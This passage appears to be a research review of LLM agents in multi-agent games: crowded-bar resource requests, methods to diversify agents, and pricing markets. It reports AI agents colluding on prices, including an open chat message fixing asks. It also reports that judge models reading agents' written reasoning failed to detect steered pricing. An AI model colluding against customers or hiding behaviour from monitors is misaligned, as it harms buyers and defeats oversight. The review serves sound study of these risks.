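In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a small version of the crowded-bar game. In every round, each agent decides whether to request one unit of a shared resource, such as electricity. Requesting wins if total demand stays within capacity, and holding back wins if it doesn't. The main comparison has four agents and two units.

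If each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to request a unit, demand would exceed capacity in 31.25% of rounds. Demand actually exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and in 72.5% with larger ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents see the same recent history and reason about it in similar ways, so when demand has been low, they all expect room and request a unit.

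All four agents lose whenever they make the same choice. If they all request, demand is too high, and if they all hold back, they leave room unused. Agents that apply the same fixed rule to the same history therefore lose every round, however clever the rule is. A rationality instruction would not solve this problem, because it doesn't specify which two agents should hold back.

Even partial similarity makes total demand vary more. If *N* agents each request with the same probability, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be if they chose independently. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large.

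But correlation alone cannot produce an overload rate of 72.5%. An overload requires at least three requests, so if demand averaged two requests per round, which is the capacity, at most two thirds of rounds could be overloaded. The larger models must therefore have requested too often on average. Four agents choosing independently, each requesting 74% of the time, would cause about as many overloads. The result is better evidence that the agents all requested too often than that they changed their choices together. In separate runs where three agents shared a personality prompt, the researchers' measure showed little correlation between the agents' choices.

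Mori and Johnson also caution that their 43 runs varied personality prompts and randomization methods along with model size. Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-player runs with large models in a cluster whose members requested during an overload in an average of 20.6% of all rounds, but an overload rate of 72.5% would require an average of at least 54%.

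The harm may also depend on how scarce the resource is. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that more sophisticated groups of agents do better or worse depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Its main experiments used groups of seven very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters each.

### Making agents less alike

Using different models is the simplest way to reduce unwanted matching. In the naming experiment, replacing one of two copies with a different model lowered matching from 27% to 8% when the agents were rewarded for differing. It also lowered matching from 72% to 52% when they were rewarded for matching, so a developer has to know which of these the agents' task will reward.

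Choosing at random from a list worked even better. Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of the models to list 100 valid answers, or every month or letter, and then pick one at random. When one copy of a model used this method and the other tried to differ, they matched 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models without it. When both copies used it, they matched 12% of the time. Truly random draws would match only about 2% of the time even if the lists were identical, so the models were not choosing very randomly. Ordinary software could make the draw instead.

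A higher sampling temperature reduced matching between copies in all three versions of the naming task, which helps only when differing is rewarded. When differing was rewarded, the copies matched more often than people did, even at the highest temperature each model allowed. In Riedl's preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased a group's odds of finding the target by about 50%.

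Raising the temperature varies the wording of a model's reasoning, but the model may still make the same choice. Mori and Johnson therefore also tried reversing each agent's final decision with a probability of 15%, and report that this kept choices more varied than a temperature of 0.7 did. With these reversals, two agents that would otherwise always choose alike would differ in about 25% of rounds. Because the reversals are random, however, they can turn a good decision into a bad one.

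Personas have had mixed results. Ballestero and colleagues gave the models the age, sex, job, ethnicity and education of 50 of their human participants. This moved the matching rates of copies of the same model closer to those of people, but the copies still did worse than people when differing was rewarded. For pairs of different models, personas did not help when differing was rewarded and hurt performance when matching was rewarded. In Riedl's task, personas raised the success rate from 60% to 75% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% for Qwen3, but made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

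Agents given the same personality can choose alike even when that personality is contrarian. Mori and Johnson told all three agents in one group that they liked to do the opposite of what most people would do. With one unit available, demand exceeded capacity in 70% of rounds, compared with the 25.9% expected if each agent had requested a unit with a probability of one third. The rate was 25% for a group of three cautious agents and 89% for a group of three optimists.

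## Pricing games and the risk of tacit collusion

Sellers that agree to charge a high price form a cartel. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models with a chat channel openly agreed on high prices, and one wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to react to its prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) notes that the law in major economies penalizes explicit collusion but largely permits tacit collusion. Since tacit collusion depends on what each seller believes about its rivals, telling agents that their rivals are rational could affect it.

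### One belief, two prices

Most of the experiments below use the same simulated market. Two sellers each make a product for $1 per unit and choose their prices at the same time, period after period. A seller that charges *p*₁ against a rival's *p*₂ sells

100 × *E*₁ / (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + 1) units, where *E* = exp((2 − *p*) / 0.25).

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, is about $1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, is about $1.93. The table shows each seller's profit per period at these two prices, with the row seller's profit first.

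| | Rival charges $1.93 | Rival charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $1.93** | $33.8, $33.8 | $11.8, $36.8 |
| **Seller charges $1.47** | $36.8, $11.8 | $22.3, $22.3 |

With only these two prices, the market is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller that can choose any price does even better by undercutting slightly less. Its best response to $1.93 is about $1.66, which earns $41.2.

Suppose a seller believes that its rational rival will charge $1.93 until somebody undercuts, and $1.47 from then on. Undercutting gains the seller $7.4 once and costs it $11.5 in every later period. As in the repeated dilemma, the seller has no incentive to undercut if it is patient enough, which here means a continuation weight of at least 0.39.

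If the seller instead believes that its rational rival will charge $1.47 in every period, whatever happens, it should also charge $1.47, because charging $1.93 would earn it $11.8 rather than $22.3. Like permanent defection in the repeated dilemma, charging $1.47 in every period is rational for both sellers. A seller that believes its rival is rational could therefore rationally charge either price.

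A model that reasons about only one period at a time will tend towards the lower price. If it expects a rational rival to answer a price of $1.93 with $1.66, its best response is $1.55. The best response to that is $1.51, and further steps approach $1.47. Telling a model that its rivals are rational could therefore lower prices if it reasons this way, but support high prices if it considers retaliation.

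### Two prompts that changed prices

Most later work builds on an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in this market. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, then wrote plans for itself to read in the next period. The agents did not know the demand formula and were not told that their rival was a computer program.

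*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reprints the two prompts that Fish and colleagues compared. Both make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore different strategies. The profit prompt adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead suggests trying risky or aggressive options and says that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

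Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each prompt and measured prices over the last 50. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the profit prompt, with total profits close to the monopoly level and some prices above $1.93 (after adjusting for different currency scales). They found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

The prompts differ in their wording about profit and undercutting, and neither mentions whether the rival is rational. The experiment therefore shows that a few words can change prices, but it does not test the effect of telling an agent that its rival is rational.

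Another test by Fish and colleagues examines the role of beliefs more directly. They reset finished markets to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its price again. The new prices were substantially higher. Concern about price wars therefore affects what the agents charge, but the inserted text combines a prediction about the rival with advice on what to do, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

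That worry may be exaggerated. Fish and colleagues also estimated how agents react to each other's prices. With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 10 cents more for each extra dollar its rival had charged in the previous period, and about half of any change in its own price carried over to the next period. If agents reacted to a large cut in the same proportion, a seller could permanently cut its price from $1.93 to $1.66 and its rival would lower its own price by only about 5 cents. The seller would then earn about $39 per period, more than the $33.8 from keeping its price high. Agents might react more strongly to a large cut, but the measured reactions alone are too weak to make undercutting unprofitable.

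### Patience, information and the number of sellers

A rational seller can be patient or short-sighted, and the difference greatly affects prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same market with agents based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They told patient agents to give future profits a weight of 0.95 and short-sighted agents to give them a weight of 0. They ran ten markets per condition, each for up to 1,000 periods.

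| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 |

Most differences between the two agents lowered prices, but a difference in model size lowered them very little. The larger model tended to hold a steady high price, and the smaller one learned to follow it. Pairing a patient agent with a much simpler learning algorithm also kept prices low, at $1.51 when the algorithm had stopped learning and $1.58 when it was still learning.

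The effect of hiding the rival's prices fits the theory, because a seller cannot punish undercutting that it doesn't notice. In the two-seller example, if the rival detects undercutting only a quarter of the time, the continuation weight needed to sustain the high price rises from 0.39 to 0.72. In the experiment, the agent that saw both prices noticed that its rival's price stayed at about $1.60 and undercut it slightly. Telling the other agent that its rival was rational would not have revealed the rival's prices.

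Keppo and colleagues understate how far larger groups priced above the competitive level, because they compare every group with the two-seller benchmark of $1.47. They conclude that collusion fails to emerge with five sellers, whose price was only 3% above that benchmark. By their own demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The three groups' prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above these levels. The three sellers charged $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for a group of that size, though the agents may have settled on it partly because it is a round number.

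### Deployment and training

How a developer connects the model to the market can matter as much as the prompt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so the competitive price is close to cost. Most standard learning algorithms end up near that price. Language model agents sustained high prices against copies of themselves when they set one price per period and saw the full record of both sellers' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents instead saw summaries of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices once every 25 periods.

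Customers can also pay too much when the sellers' prices differ. In some mixed pairs, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

Making agents more rational doesn't necessarily raise prices. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on solved games to maximize its own payoff. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, while the trained version charged less but still more than the competitive price. With a prompt that emphasized competition, the trained version charged the competitive price and the original charged slightly more. The training games, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which each player moves once, may have taught the model to ignore later retaliation. This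 training changes how an agent pursues its own goal but doesn't specify what it should believe about its rival.

A shared instruction can also evolve towards collusion without anyone writing it for that purpose. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) starts two sellers with no extra instruction, then uses their market results to repeatedly revise a text that both receive. It reports that this makes collusion stable. A developer who selects prompts by profit could likewise end up with one that raises prices, however it describes the rival.

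### Telling agents not to collude

Three models each responded differently to an instruction to avoid collusion. Keppo and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in five markets per condition. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* covers the other two models, and its main results come from 20 markets per condition.

| Model | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
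|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | $1.67 | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | $1.47 |
| GPT-5-mini, patient agents | $2.31 | $1.04 |

The small DeepSeek model's profits suggest that its higher price reflects confusion rather than stronger collusion. Two sellers that both charged $1.90 would each earn about $33.7 per period. These sellers earned $24.4, less than the $27.4 they earned without the instruction, so their prices must often have been mismatched or far too high. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also describes the model as becoming less rational. The paper's claim that collusion persists despite instructions therefore rests on this small model and does not hold for GPT-5.4, which priced at the competitive level.

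The two GPT models may have behaved differently because only GPT-5.4 was given starting prices. Its prompt included an initial round with prices within 5 cents of the competitive price, so it could avoid collusion by staying there. Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini no starting prices, and it may have used the unit cost of $1 as its reference instead. GPT-5-mini also chose poor prices, some too high and some too low. At $2.31, well above the monopoly price, each seller would earn about $24, barely more than under competition, and at $1.04 each would earn about $2. Short-sighted copies of GPT-5-mini charged $1.05 even without the instruction, so the instruction may have made the patient copies behave as if they were short-sighted.

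Warnings about monitoring had more consistent effects. Garra used the profit prompt with DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model, and added a warning that an antitrust regulator was watching the market. The average price fell from $1.73 to $1.58. With the small DeepSeek model, telling agents that the government was monitoring both their behaviour and their thoughts lowered the price from $1.67 to $1.57. The studies seem to disagree more than they do, because Garra measures collusion by prices and the other study measures it by profits. If we use prices for both, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by a little more than half in each case. (Garra ran only seven markets per condition, so the size of that effect is uncertain.)

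Changing the payoffs worked better than the warning. Garra deducted a penalty from profits when prices stayed high, without telling the agents, and the average price fell to $1.51. Adding a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47 lowered the other two sellers' prices to $1.33, below the competitive level for that market.

A developer also cannot rely on the agents' written reasoning to tell whether an instruction has led to collusion. In the small DeepSeek model, researchers added a fixed pattern to the internal activity that produces each word. The average price ranged from $1.49 to $1.77, depending on the strength and direction of the change, but a model that judged the written reasoning always put the probability that it showed collusion between 32% and 34%. Six other judge models also failed to detect the change in behaviour. Written text can influence a price without revealing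 everything else that does, so this result is compatible with the finding that inserted plans about price wars raise prices.

### What sellers are told about their rivals

None of these pricing experiments varies whether a seller's prompt describes its rival as rational. The closest evidence comes from two other prompts given to the small DeepSeek model.

One prompt recommended working with the competitor to raise prices and warned that undercutting could start a price war. This prompt gave the agent much of the belief that sustains high prices, but the average price was $1.66, almost the same as the $1.67 without it. A prompt that explicitly ordered the agent to collude raised the price to $1.78. The plans inserted in the GPT-4 experiment did raise prices, perhaps because that model was more capable or because it treated the plans as its own.

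The other prompt describes the rival's goals. The researchers replaced price, profit and sales with letters, so that the task looked like an abstract mathematics problem. In a longer version, they added that "all users have matching incentives and a reciprocal impact" and that each should consider how the other would respond. The average price fell from $2.83 to about $2.40. Both prices are far above the monopoly price, which would have earned the sellers the most, so the drop brought them closer to it. But the longer version also explained how the variables were related, which could have improved the result without changing the agents' beliefs about the rival.

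A direct test could add "The other seller is rational" to either prompt from the GPT-4 experiment. Further conditions could say whether the other seller cares about long-run profit or only the current period. If prices differed between these two conditions, the cause would be the rival's patience, which the word "rational" does not specify.
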